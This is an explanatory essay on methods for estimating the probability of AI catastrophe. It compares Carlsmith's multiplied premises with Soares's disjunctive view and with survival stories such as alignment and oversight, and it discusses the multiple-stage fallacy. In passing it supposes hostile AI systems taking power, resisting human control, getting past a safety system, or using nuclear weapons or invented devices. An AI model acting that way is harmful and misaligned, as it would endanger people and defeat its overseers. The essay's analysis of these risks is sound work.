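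On containment, Carlsmith expected smaller disasters to provoke a response. He imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and thought this could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds but doubted that it would happen, because he thought a system able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone. He also cited the coronavirus, a "10 trillion dollar warning shot" that he did not expect to make governments take pandemic risk seriously. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, though he pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

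Carlsmith partly accepted the point about scale. He had been thinking of raising his 40% probability for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a total loss of human power, because the two might occur together more often than he had allowed. Raising it to 80% would double the product of his six premises to about 10%.

Soares also suspected that multiplying many stages makes the answer too low. But he had a separate complaint, which was that Carlsmith had given the conjunction to catastrophe and not to survival. To show how the opposite choice would look, he wrote a sample argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three things are true:

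- People have at least 20 years to prepare.
- The technical problem of making AI safe turns out to be pretty easy.
- The researchers are competent and take the problem seriously.

Soares wrote that someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these three conditions for survival probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these were not his own numbers.

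Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on whether survival needs all three conditions. A mediocre group of researchers might solve an easy problem, and humanity might get through with less than 20 years' notice. If humanity is sure to survive when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival is 46%, about twice the product of the three conditions' probabilities.

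In 2022 Soares made a longer case for the view that ruin is the default. EA Forum uses it as the standard example of a disjunctive model of AI risk, with Carlsmith's report as the conjunctive one. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and named many things that would have to go right, in three areas:

- The state of the world: There must be a way to use early advanced AI to stop anyone else's AI from destroying the world. A leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out, because its rivals are either years behind or equally cautious. Governments must not get in the way.
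- The technical work: Safety researchers must have a central part in building the AI. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have such a system to study.
- The organisation itself: The team must care about safety in the right way. Its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, its staff must recognise warning signs, and nobody may leak the technology.

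Soares did not multiply the probabilities of these requirements together. Some requirements can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. They are also linked, mainly through what he sees as humanity's general lack of competence. If he is wrong about that, many of them become easier to meet at once. He therefore accepted that no list of problems could push the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged humanity.

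Such a link can change the estimate greatly. Suppose survival has ten requirements, and there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent. A competent humanity meets each requirement with 95% probability, and an incompetent one with 50%. Each requirement then has a 59% chance of being met. Multiplying ten of those chances as if they were independent gives a 0.5% chance of survival, but the correct figure is 12%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent.

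### Four ways to survive

Philosophers have since turned Carlsmith's question around. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), ask how humanity could avoid destruction by AI, and describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
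- Oversight: Humans can reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying them.

Any one of these is enough, so survival is a disjunction and doom requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, one after another. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads, and it tosses the next coin only after a tail. The probability of doom is:

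P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that failure) × P(alignment fails, given both failures) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

If each story has a 90% chance of failing, the chance of doom is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each has a 50% chance of failing, it is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues work through five imaginary forecasters, who give each story the following chances of success once the earlier ones have failed:

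| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Fan of a cultural plateau | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Fan of alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The pessimist's figure for doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each story. A forecaster who isn't sure of her inputs will also end up with a wide range. If she gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, the chance of doom lies between 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues put the lower end at roughly 24%, which seems to be a slip, since 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

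They conclude that the chance of doom is significant, say at least 5%, because each story faces serious difficulties. Researchers have money, talent and a record of steady progress, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban would need the whole world to agree, but each country has a reason to carry on. Powerful AI systems might compete with people for resources or resist human plans to control them. They suppose that the two kinds of plateau together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. Alignment or oversight would then have to work more than 75% of the time when neither plateau occurs to keep the chance of doom below 5%.

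Part of their pessimism comes from the length of time they consider. Carlsmith's figures stop at 2070, but Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. Oversight is a single item on a list of alternatives, but over that period it is also a conjunction, because it must work every year against systems that keep improving. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years would be 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 19,500.

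The calculation also depends on how closely the failures are linked. Cappelen and colleagues first describe the challenges to the four stories as structurally independent, but they later acknowledge that alignment and oversight overlap, because AI systems in conflict with humanity will also be harder to control. If the moderate optimist overlooked this, and oversight has only a 20% chance of working once alignment has failed, her estimate of the probability of doom should rise from 6.25% to 10%.

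### Why one product can be too low and another too high

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, admired this method but warned in a commentary that it can overestimate the chance of doom, because the list may leave out important ways to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of which have goals that conflict with ours. Humans can't control them, but no single system can take over because the others would stop it. Dung compares this to why no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe. Each of us is too weak to do it alone, and large groups who might want to do it struggle to coordinate.

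Cappelen and colleagues had counted such a standoff as an extreme case of oversight. Dung finds this a strange use of the word, since humans wouldn't be detecting or disabling anything. But his main point is that a forecaster who wasn't thinking of standoffs when she estimated the chance that oversight would work has set it too low, even if the definition covers them.

For the same reason, he argues, it doesn't help to add a fifth story called "any other way to survive". Nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it. The students and mechanics who judged incomplete fault trees had this trouble with "all other problems". Still, a fifth story with a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed would lower the pessimist's 66% to 52%, and the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues also raised the possibility of other survival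 stories but saw no obvious reason why they would vindicate the strong optimist.

Dung sees the opposite weakness in arguments like Carlsmith's. Any one argument for doom covers only some of the ways it could happen, so it gives a lower bound on the probability. Survival stories give an upper bound. He recommends using both to find a range, and checking that the lower bound is not above the upper one. If it is, at least one estimate must be wrong.

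Both methods estimate the probability of doom by multiplying, but they err in opposite directions. Carlsmith's six premises are together sufficient for a catastrophe but not all necessary, so the true probability can be higher than their product. The other method multiplies the probabilities that each of four survival stories fails. The failure of all four is supposed to be necessary for doom, but humanity might still survive in some other way, so the true probability can be lower than the product.

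Dung's consistency check works best when one person makes both estimates and both are of the same event. Soares's 77% is higher than the imaginary pessimist's 66% even though it covers a much shorter period, so Soares could not accept the pessimist's figures. But the two estimates aren't of quite the same event. Cappelen and colleagues count a future as survival if AI rules politically but leaves people free in their personal lives, whereas Carlsmith thinks a permanent and unintended loss of human power would very probably be an existential catastrophe.

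### Catastrophes without a takeover

An estimate that covers only one route to catastrophe can leave out much of the risk. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates the risk if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board, by 2070. It gives about a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, and about a 12% chance of existential catastrophe related to AGI in any way. About half of the total therefore comes from other routes, such as AI making some other existential risk worse.

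An AI catastrophe might build up gradually instead of happening in a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. In the "decisive" hypothesis, a highly advanced AI system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions over a long period, which interact and weaken society's ability to recover until another shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

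The smaller disruptions are problems that people usually class as ethical or social. Kasirzadeh lists six kinds:

- AI systems and owners that nobody can hold to account
- unfair or biased decisions
- misinformation
- loss of privacy
- malicious use
- threats to political, economic and environmental stability

She compares their build-up to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

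Carlsmith's product doesn't include this route, because none of the disruptions has to come from an AI system seeking power. The supposed upper bound from the survival stories may not cover it either. Cappelen and colleagues count a technical plateau as survival, but on Kasirzadeh's hypothesis AI could wreck a society without becoming extremely powerful. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that any AI able to contribute to such a collapse is "extremely powerful" in their sense, since they define the term by the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. A technical plateau would then be much less likely, because it would have to stop AI at a far lower level.

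Accumulation falls between needing every condition and needing only one. Suppose each of the six problems has an independent 20% chance of becoming severe, and society can cope with any two of them but not with three. The chance of three or more is 10%. If any one were enough for catastrophe, the chance would be 74%, and if all six were needed, it would be 0.006%. Kasirzadeh also expects the problems to make one another worse. If this raised each problem's chance of becoming severe to 30%, the chance of three or more would rise to 26%.

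Those numbers are only an illustration. Kasirzadeh describes a possible chain of causes but does not estimate its probability. A collapse of this kind would also be hard to attribute to AI. If a pandemic struck a society that AI had weakened, historians might name only the pandemic as the cause.

### Does the form of the argument settle anything?

One can write any event as a conjunction or as a disjunction. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and someone tosses an independent fair coin. The catastrophe happens exactly when two statements are both true: "there is a catastrophe or the coin lands heads" and "there is a catastrophe or the coin lands tails". Each has a 55% chance. If one is true, the other has about an 18% chance, so the product is still 10%. The catastrophe now looks conjunctive but is no less likely. It is also the disjunction of "a catastrophe and heads" and "a catastrophe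 and tails", each with a 5% chance.

Carlsmith rewrote his own argument in this way. In the appendix to his report, humanity avoids the scenario if any of his six premises is false, and the probability is about 95%. His original figures show where the 95% comes from:

| What prevents the catastrophe | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible by 2070 | 35 |
| They are feasible, but incentives to build them are weak | 13 |
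| Safe ones are not much harder to build | 31 |
| Unsafe ones do less than $1 trillion of damage | 7 |
| The damage is greater, but humanity keeps its power | 8 |
| Humanity loses its power, but this is not a catastrophe | 0.3 |

The rewriting did not reassure Soares, because survival still required only one of several conditions to hold and the numbers were the same. He wanted an argument in which survival required several conditions to hold together, with new probability estimates.

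Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are more conjunctive than others. He gave the example of a prediction that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Soares agreed that such differences exist. But that prediction is absurd because each event is rare and hardly more likely given the others. Having many conditions doesn't by itself make a prediction unlikely, since a prediction that the sun will rise every day for the next year has 365 conditions and is practically certain.

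Most arguments about AI also contain both forms at different levels. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) describes a disjunction within a single step, from building a certain kind of AGI to that AGI quickly outperforming humans. Any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could be enough. For the step at which AI systems take power from humanity, Carlsmith's report similarly lists methods they might use, such as hacking computers, making money, persuading or paying people to help, and taking over automated factories. He emphasises the obstacles to each. Even so, if five independent methods each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 41% of the time. That is close to the 40% he chose for this step, though he did not calculate it that way.

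Calling the risk "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" therefore doesn't replace an estimate of the separate steps or determine who has the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a focus on survival stories puts that burden on people who doubt the danger. Dung thinks neither side can treat its view as true by default. His position is easier to defend, because rewriting an argument adds no evidence.

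Carlsmith and Soares mostly disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special. Carlsmith gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems "just do what you train them to do", in which case a catastrophe would require an unusual failure. Soares thinks survival would take an unusual success, because making a powerful system fully defer to humans requires a mastery of its inner workings that researchers are far from having. Evidence about how trained systems behave when they gain new abilities could change either estimate, regardless of which outcome is described as a conjunction.

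They also disagree about how strongly the steps are linked. Carlsmith suggested treating any shared cause as a separate premise, such as very fast progress in AI, general incompetence in government and society, or the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI is right about most of these questions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that MIRI's general picture is correct. If the chance of catastrophe is 90% when it is correct and 3% when it is not, the overall chance is about 20%, and 18 percentage points of that come from the possibility that MIRI is right. A forecaster would then learn more by testing MIRI's picture than by refining the 3%.

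But Carlsmith doubted that everything is linked. The difficulty of making AI safe, for instance, seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how well society responds. A forecaster might still link them in her estimates because she trusts the same people on all three questions.

Attempts to prevent one kind of catastrophe can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between controlling AI and distributing it. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies may reduce some dangers, but it could also concentrate power. Suppose misuse and a seizure of power each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and never occur together. If restrictions halve the risk from misuse but double the risk from a seizure of power, the total risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 12.5%.

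Cappelen and colleagues give a harsher example. In 2030, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing in advance to use any accident or near miss as grounds for banning dangerous research. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing a given accident avoids its harm and may barely change the chance of a ban.

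## Does multiplying stages give answers that are too low?

Carlsmith arrived at about 5% by splitting an event into stages and multiplying their conditional probabilities, a method called stage decomposition. Soares suspected that using many stages makes the answer too low, and some critics call the method a fallacy.

Their standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages, from a "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Six factors of 50% multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but traders on prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump won the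 nomination.

Yudkowsky attacked this way of reasoning in a Facebook post at the time, under the name "multiple-stage fallacy". People commit it, he wrote, when they break an event into stages, multiply their way to a tiny number, and defend the number by warning everyone else about the conjunction fallacy. He blamed three errors:

- They treat a step as necessary although the outcome could happen without it.
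- They estimate a later step without allowing for what they would have learned if all the earlier ones had come true.
- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so each extra step lowers the total even when it is almost certain.

The first error is the easiest to fix. Suppose hackers can black out a city if they steal a password (20% likely) and then go unnoticed (50% likely). Multiplying gives a 10% chance of a blackout. But if they could also get in by bribing an employee, with an independent 20% chance of success, their chance of getting in is 36% and the chance of a blackout is 18%. Yudkowsky didn't think this error mattered much in Silver's case, and Carlsmith had already allowed for it.

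### What success would teach

The second error can be far larger. A jar holds beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. The chance that the first 100 beans out of the jar are all blue is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue then so are the rest, and the other 99 factors are all 1. Multiplying 100 factors of 1/3 instead gives a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

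The stages of an election are not linked that tightly, but success at one is evidence about the next. Suppose Silver had allowed a 20% chance that he had badly misjudged Trump, in which case Trump would pass each stage with 95% probability and not 50%. The chance of passing all six is then 16%, ten times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that Silver was wrong. After four successes, the chance that he had misjudged Trump would have risen from 20% to 77%, and the chance of passing the last two stages would have been 75%. (The exact match with the prediction markets is luck.)

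Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should update in this way don't do it enough, because imagining a surprise moves them less than experiencing one. He also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long series of probabilities to estimate whether cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones went well. A reader of the exchange doubted that anyone could do this properly for about 30 steps. Kaufman's figures gave roughly a 3% chance that a person would be frozen, and stay frozen, without mishap. If that happened, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make the later steps more likely to succeed too.

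One critic of stage decomposition looked for links of this kind in the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers. Six stages make 15 pairs, and the correlation was positive in 13 of them, so reviewers who gave one stage a high probability tended to give the other a high probability too. If each correlation had an independent, even chance of being positive, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time. But the critic told readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations are not independent, since each stage appears in five of them. The critic had also dropped one reviewer and filled gaps in Soares's figures by splitting a single number evenly over several stages, and admitted that they might not have published the calculation if it had gone the other way.

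Even if this result were solid, it wouldn't show that any reviewer's answer was too low. If one reviewer is consistently pessimistic and another consistently optimistic, their estimates for the stages will be positively correlated, even if each reviewer has conditioned every stage perfectly on the earlier ones. The correlations matter more when combining the reviewers' answers.

### Steps that deserve 99%

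The third error is rounding each step's probability down, which can happen even when someone is right about the causes. Twenty-four steps at 95% each multiply to 29%. If the true total is 90%, the steps must average about 99.6%. Rounding each of those down to 99% gives a total of 79%, and rounding down to 98% gives 62%.

Few people are comfortable giving a probability as high as 99.6%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Yudkowsky points out that the traders' 75% for Trump's last two stages must have come from something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, and that both figures would have sounded rash without a market to back them. When people avoid high figures like these, their estimates for each stage are underconfident, and multiplying them gives an overconfident result that is too close to zero. Each added stage lowers the result further, so a sceptic who wants a low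 number can get one by adding stages.

Yudkowsky says that he has never used the method and that nobody else should.

### In defence of stages

That advice goes too far. The chain rule is a theorem, so if every conditional probability is right, the product is exactly the probability that all the steps happen. A critic who finds the total too low must think that some factor is too low or that some route is missing, and should say which. Kaufman wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. Several commenters agreed with him, complaining that the label lets critics dismiss an estimate for using stages without finding a mistake in it. One recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used stages all the time. This is only a recollection, but it is some evidence against the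 view that the method is bound to fail.

People who forecast an outcome in one go can also overlook necessary conditions. A mayor might say that a new factory has a 60% chance of opening by 2030. Asked about each step, he might then give 70% for the permit, 70% for the financing once there is a permit, and 60% for finishing the building on time once there is money, which multiply to 29%. Bar-Hillel's bettors made the same mistake when they overestimated their chance of drawing seven red marbles in a row. People tend to overestimate a long conjunction when they judge it as a whole, but cautious estimates of each step make the product too low. We can't determine from probability theory alone which bias is larger for a given question.

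The same error can make estimates too high when there are several possible routes to disaster. With ten independent routes, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 65% if each has a 10% chance, and 26% if each has a 3% chance. A forecaster who raises each estimate from 3% to 10% only because lower figures sound complacent will more than double the total. This is the same reluctance to give high probabilities as before, since safety requires all ten routes to fail and she won't put the chance of failure at 97% for any of them. The other two errors also have counterparts, because some routes may not be enough to cause a disaster by themselves, and routes with a common cause may add little to the total risk beyond the first.

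This version is harder to catch because people seldom write out the sum. They call a risk "disjunctive", list a dozen ways it could happen, and leave the reader with the impression that the probability is high.

### Apollo

Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back. According to the foreword of NASA's fault tree handbook, the result was "unacceptably low" and discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. By one account, the estimate was below 5%.

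This was much too low as a forecast of the missions that flew. Six of the seven attempts to land succeeded, and all nine crews that travelled to the Moon came home. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more landings in seven attempts would be about one in ten million.

It is less clear which error was to blame. The handbook describes the work only as a calculation "of some sort". The engineers may have underestimated the reliability of each part. They may also have treated optional steps as necessary, for example by assuming that any oxygen tank failure would kill the crew. Apollo 13 lost its oxygen, but the astronauts survived by using the lunar lander as a lifeboat. Or the number may have been about right for the early design, which engineers then improved, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967.

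NASA's next decision is a warning to critics of multiplying stages as well as to those who do it. According to Jones (2018), *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, the agency designed the Shuttle without risk analysis, on the assumption that good engineering would make it very safe. Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights killed their crews. Jones calls the decision to abandon risk analysis the ultimate cause of those deaths. That seems to blame one decision for too much, and he accepts that the immediate cause of the Challenger disaster was a mistaken launch. But NASA had replaced an estimate that was too pessimistic with an assumption that was too optimistic and that engineers could not check part by part. Multiplying stages at least shows which factors are weak, even when the product is too low.

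### Transformative AI by 2043

The best-known product of this kind about AI came from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. It was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of between 10% and 45%. The definition was demanding. "Transformative" AGI must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to mean $25 an hour, and they required it to be in use on a large scale. Each of their ten estimates assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

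| Step, by 2043 | Estimate in 2023 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more; reliability is uneven |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Largely true for work on a computer, unproven for physical skills |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | True for much of the work that models can do |
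| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Output is still far below what they thought necessary |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Chip sales are far ahead of the trend they considered |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Companies still release stronger models every few months |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | AI writes most of the leading companies' code |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Wars in Ukraine and Iran have not stopped chip production |
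| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | None has so far |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | None has so far |
| All ten | 0.4% | |

The lowest figure, 16%, rests on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that this much computing would have cost about $1 million an hour in 2023. The cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expected better hardware to cut it by a factor of 10 or 100, so the rest of the reduction had to come from AI that needs far less computing than a brain. Since nobody knew how much AI would need, they gave equal 10% chances to ten possibilities, ranging from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computing to 100,000 times as much as the brain.

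That step has held up worst. Companies now sell models that do hours of skilled programming for far less than a million dollars an hour. Those models fall short of doing nearly all human work, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests the brain is a poor guide to what useful AI costs.

They doubted the first two steps because AI had failed for decades at tasks such as driving, walking and reading X-rays, and because people need years of practice to learn a job. They wrote that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human can. But driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and a single training run prepares a model for work in law, medicine and programming. The complaint about reliability has held up better, because models that finish long and difficult tasks still sometimes fail at easy ones.

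On chips, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered growth of 50% a year in Nvidia's data-centre revenue, a pace they called "blistering". At that rate, quarterly revenue would have grown from $4 billion in early 2023 to a little under three times as much by late 2025. Nvidia reported about $51 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly twelve times the early 2023 figure. Prices have risen, so the number of chips has grown less than this. The most remains to be shown for the robot step, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought an AGI economy might need 40 million new robots a year. They invited readers who think robots unnecessary to set that step's probability to 100%, which would raise the total only to 0.7%.

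The five possible derailments are now slightly less likely to happen by 2043 because fewer years remain. The original estimate gave a 38% chance of avoiding all five. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the chance of avoiding them for the remaining years is about 45%. Someone who now gave the first three steps 90%, 90% and 80%, gave the chips and power step 80%, and left robots at 60% would get a total of 14%, about 35 times the original figure. These inputs are only illustrative, but they don't require wild optimism.

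Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge that they had committed the multiple stage fallacy. They wrote that any framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were general enough to cover most routes and that they had conditioned their probabilities properly. For instance, they assumed that if AGI were close, war and regulation would be more likely and chip factories would be built much faster.

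The second defence holds only in part. Three of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten possibilities for computing needs have AGI using more than a hundred times the computation of a human brain. Running even one such system would take about a million of the improved chips they hoped for in the late 2030s, and researchers could hardly have invented and tested it by then. But the first step assumes that they did. Removing those three possibilities raises the 16% to about 22%. The derailments have a similar problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come in the last five years, so a short interruption could push it past the deadline. But if the technical steps go quickly, there is time to recover from a war or a slump, so the later factors should rise along with the earlier ones.

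They had no answer to the third charge. None of their figures is above 95%, and they objected that a total above 10% would need probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". Ten steps need to average only about 79% to give a total of 10%. To reach the most optimistic judge's 45%, they would need to average about 92%.

Still, most of the gap between 0.4% and 14% comes from the first three steps, where the evidence has changed, not from the multiplication. A forecaster who trusted the brain comparison would have been wrong even without dividing the forecast into stages, and the mistake would have been harder to find. The 0.4% was also never an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe because, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted, an AI system that attacked humanity once, for example with an engineered virus, would not have to be cheap, versatile or widely used.

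### Averages of products

Multiplying many people's estimates and then choosing an unusual average can also give a low answer. Bates's 2022 contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6% if someone builds AGI. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

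Bates got from 18.7% to 1.6% by having a computer pick one person's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on for all six questions, then multiply the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. The 1.6% is their geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying all 5,000 products together and taking the 5,000th root.

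The essay is right that one very low answer is enough to make the product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and no later answer can raise that, since even 100% leaves it unchanged. The product can be high only if every answer is high. This explains why so many of the products are small, but it isn't a reason to summarise them with a geometric mean.

If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and one with a 10% risk, the ordinary average of the risks is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%. (Bates averages odds rather than probabilities, which makes almost no difference here.) Among 2,000 planets, half of each kind, one would expect 1 catastrophe in the first group and 100 in the second, for a total of 101, or about 5%. An insurer who charged for a 1% risk would plan for 20 claims, receive about 101, and go bankrupt.

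Bates took the method from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no aliens, which used it to answer a different question. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that there are none. The average misleads here because it is a number of civilisations, and we wanted the probability that there are none. In the AI case the quantities are already probabilities, and their ordinary average is the overall chance of catastrophe. Because the computer picks each answer independently, that average should be near 18.7% however widely the answers spread, so the whole fall to 1.6% is due to the choice of mean.

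A better argument for the geometric mean is that the 5,000 products are combinations of opinions, not possible worlds. Forecasters often use a geometric mean of odds to pool the opinions of people who disagree. Bates concedes that one could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair odds for a bet, and cares more about the spread than about any single figure. But if the products are combinations of opinions, it follows only that many combinations of people's answers multiply to a low number, not that "we probably live in a low-risk world".

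Many of those combinations are also opinions that nobody holds. If one forecaster gives each of six steps 90% and another gives each 30%, their own totals are 53% and 0.07%, with an arithmetic mean of 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 4.7%. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, as the correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers weakly suggest, mixing loses most of the cases in which every answer is high.

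Bates's survey shows a slight sign of this. Direct estimates of the risk averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the six stages gave 18.7%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Bates interprets the first two figures as agreeing. The gaps could come from combining different people's answers, or from working in stages, which may lower a person's own estimate. Comparing the product of each respondent's six answers with that respondent's direct estimate would help distinguish these explanations.

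### What would show a bias

Even that comparison would show only that two methods disagree. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires events whose outcomes become known. The Trump and Apollo cases meet that requirement, but people remember them because the low estimates failed. People rarely mention the stage-by-stage forecasts of 2% for things that then didn't happen, and if such forecasts are accurate, there should be about 49 of those for every one that did.

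A fair test would use several hundred questions collected before anyone knew the answers, and would randomly assign forecasters to give either a single estimate or a probability for each stage. If six or more events happened out of a hundred that stage-by-stage forecasts had put at 2%, bad luck would be a poor explanation, because accurate forecasts of unrelated events would have that result less than 2% of the time. The questions would also need to include likely events, to check whether using stages lowers an estimate that ought to be 90%.

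Splitting the same event into three, six and twelve steps for different groups of forecasters would test for the reluctance to say 99%. If the overall probability fell as the number of steps rose, at least some of the groups would have to be wrong. To test for the failure to update, forecasters would estimate in January how likely the third step is if the first two happen, then estimate it again in June for the cases where both had happened. If the June estimates were regularly higher and also more accurate, the January ones had not allowed enough for what forecasters would learn from the first two steps happening.

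Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way. But forecasters could start building a record now on many of the earlier steps, such as whether a company will sell a million robots or a government will halt the training of a model by a given date.

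## Would an AI catastrophe use existing weapons or new inventions?

When forecasters multiply the probabilities of a scenario's stages, each step that nobody has shown to be possible makes the scenario less likely. *When Bits Split Atoms*, an essay on the blog Atoms vs Bits, applies similar reasoning to the means a hostile AI might use. Nuclear weapons already exist, whereas the AI would first have to invent the machines that destroy humanity in many AI stories. The essay argues that a hostile AI that appeared early would more probably use nuclear weapons, so most of the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from their possible use.

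To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose a hostile AI has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe with nuclear weapons. To cause one with a new device, it must design the device (20% likely), build it (50%) and use it before anyone interferes (20%), so its chance of doing all three is 2%. If no AI ever causes both kinds of catastrophe, the total probability is 6%, and nuclear weapons account for two thirds of it.

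But the premise is about an early AI, and the conclusion is about AI catastrophes in general. A later AI would presumably be better at inventing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe through inventions is not 2% but 0.5% for an early AI and 20% for a late one, while the chance through nuclear weapons stays at 4% for both. If a hostile AI is equally likely to appear early or late, the chance through inventions is 10.25%, and nuclear weapons account for only 28% of the total. Even if four out of five hostile AIs appeared early, inventions would still account for slightly more than half.

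### Scenarios that don't contain one another

The conjunction rule applies only when every case of one event is also a case of the other. It implies that "an AI catastrophe by an invented device" and "an AI catastrophe by nuclear weapons" are each no more probable than "an AI catastrophe by any means". It can't rank the first two against each other, even though the story with an invented device has more conditions in it, because a catastrophe by an invented device isn't a kind of nuclear catastrophe. For the same reason, the rule can't settle whether Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller or a librarian.

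To rank them, a forecaster has to compare conditional probabilities. Both scenarios need a hostile AI, so the chance that one appears cancels out:

P(nuclear catastrophe by AI) / P(invented-device catastrophe by AI) = P(nuclear catastrophe given hostile AI) / P(invented-device catastrophe given hostile AI)

The top of the right-hand fraction depends heavily on how well governments guard their weapons. The bottom depends on how good the AI is at research and whether it can get access to laboratories and factories. If better safeguards cut the 4% to 0.4%, the invented device, at 2%, becomes five times as likely as the weapons, though it has just as many unproven parts as before.

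Those safeguards are hard to evaluate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) interviewed 32 experts for a 2025 report. One concern from the interviews was that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy.

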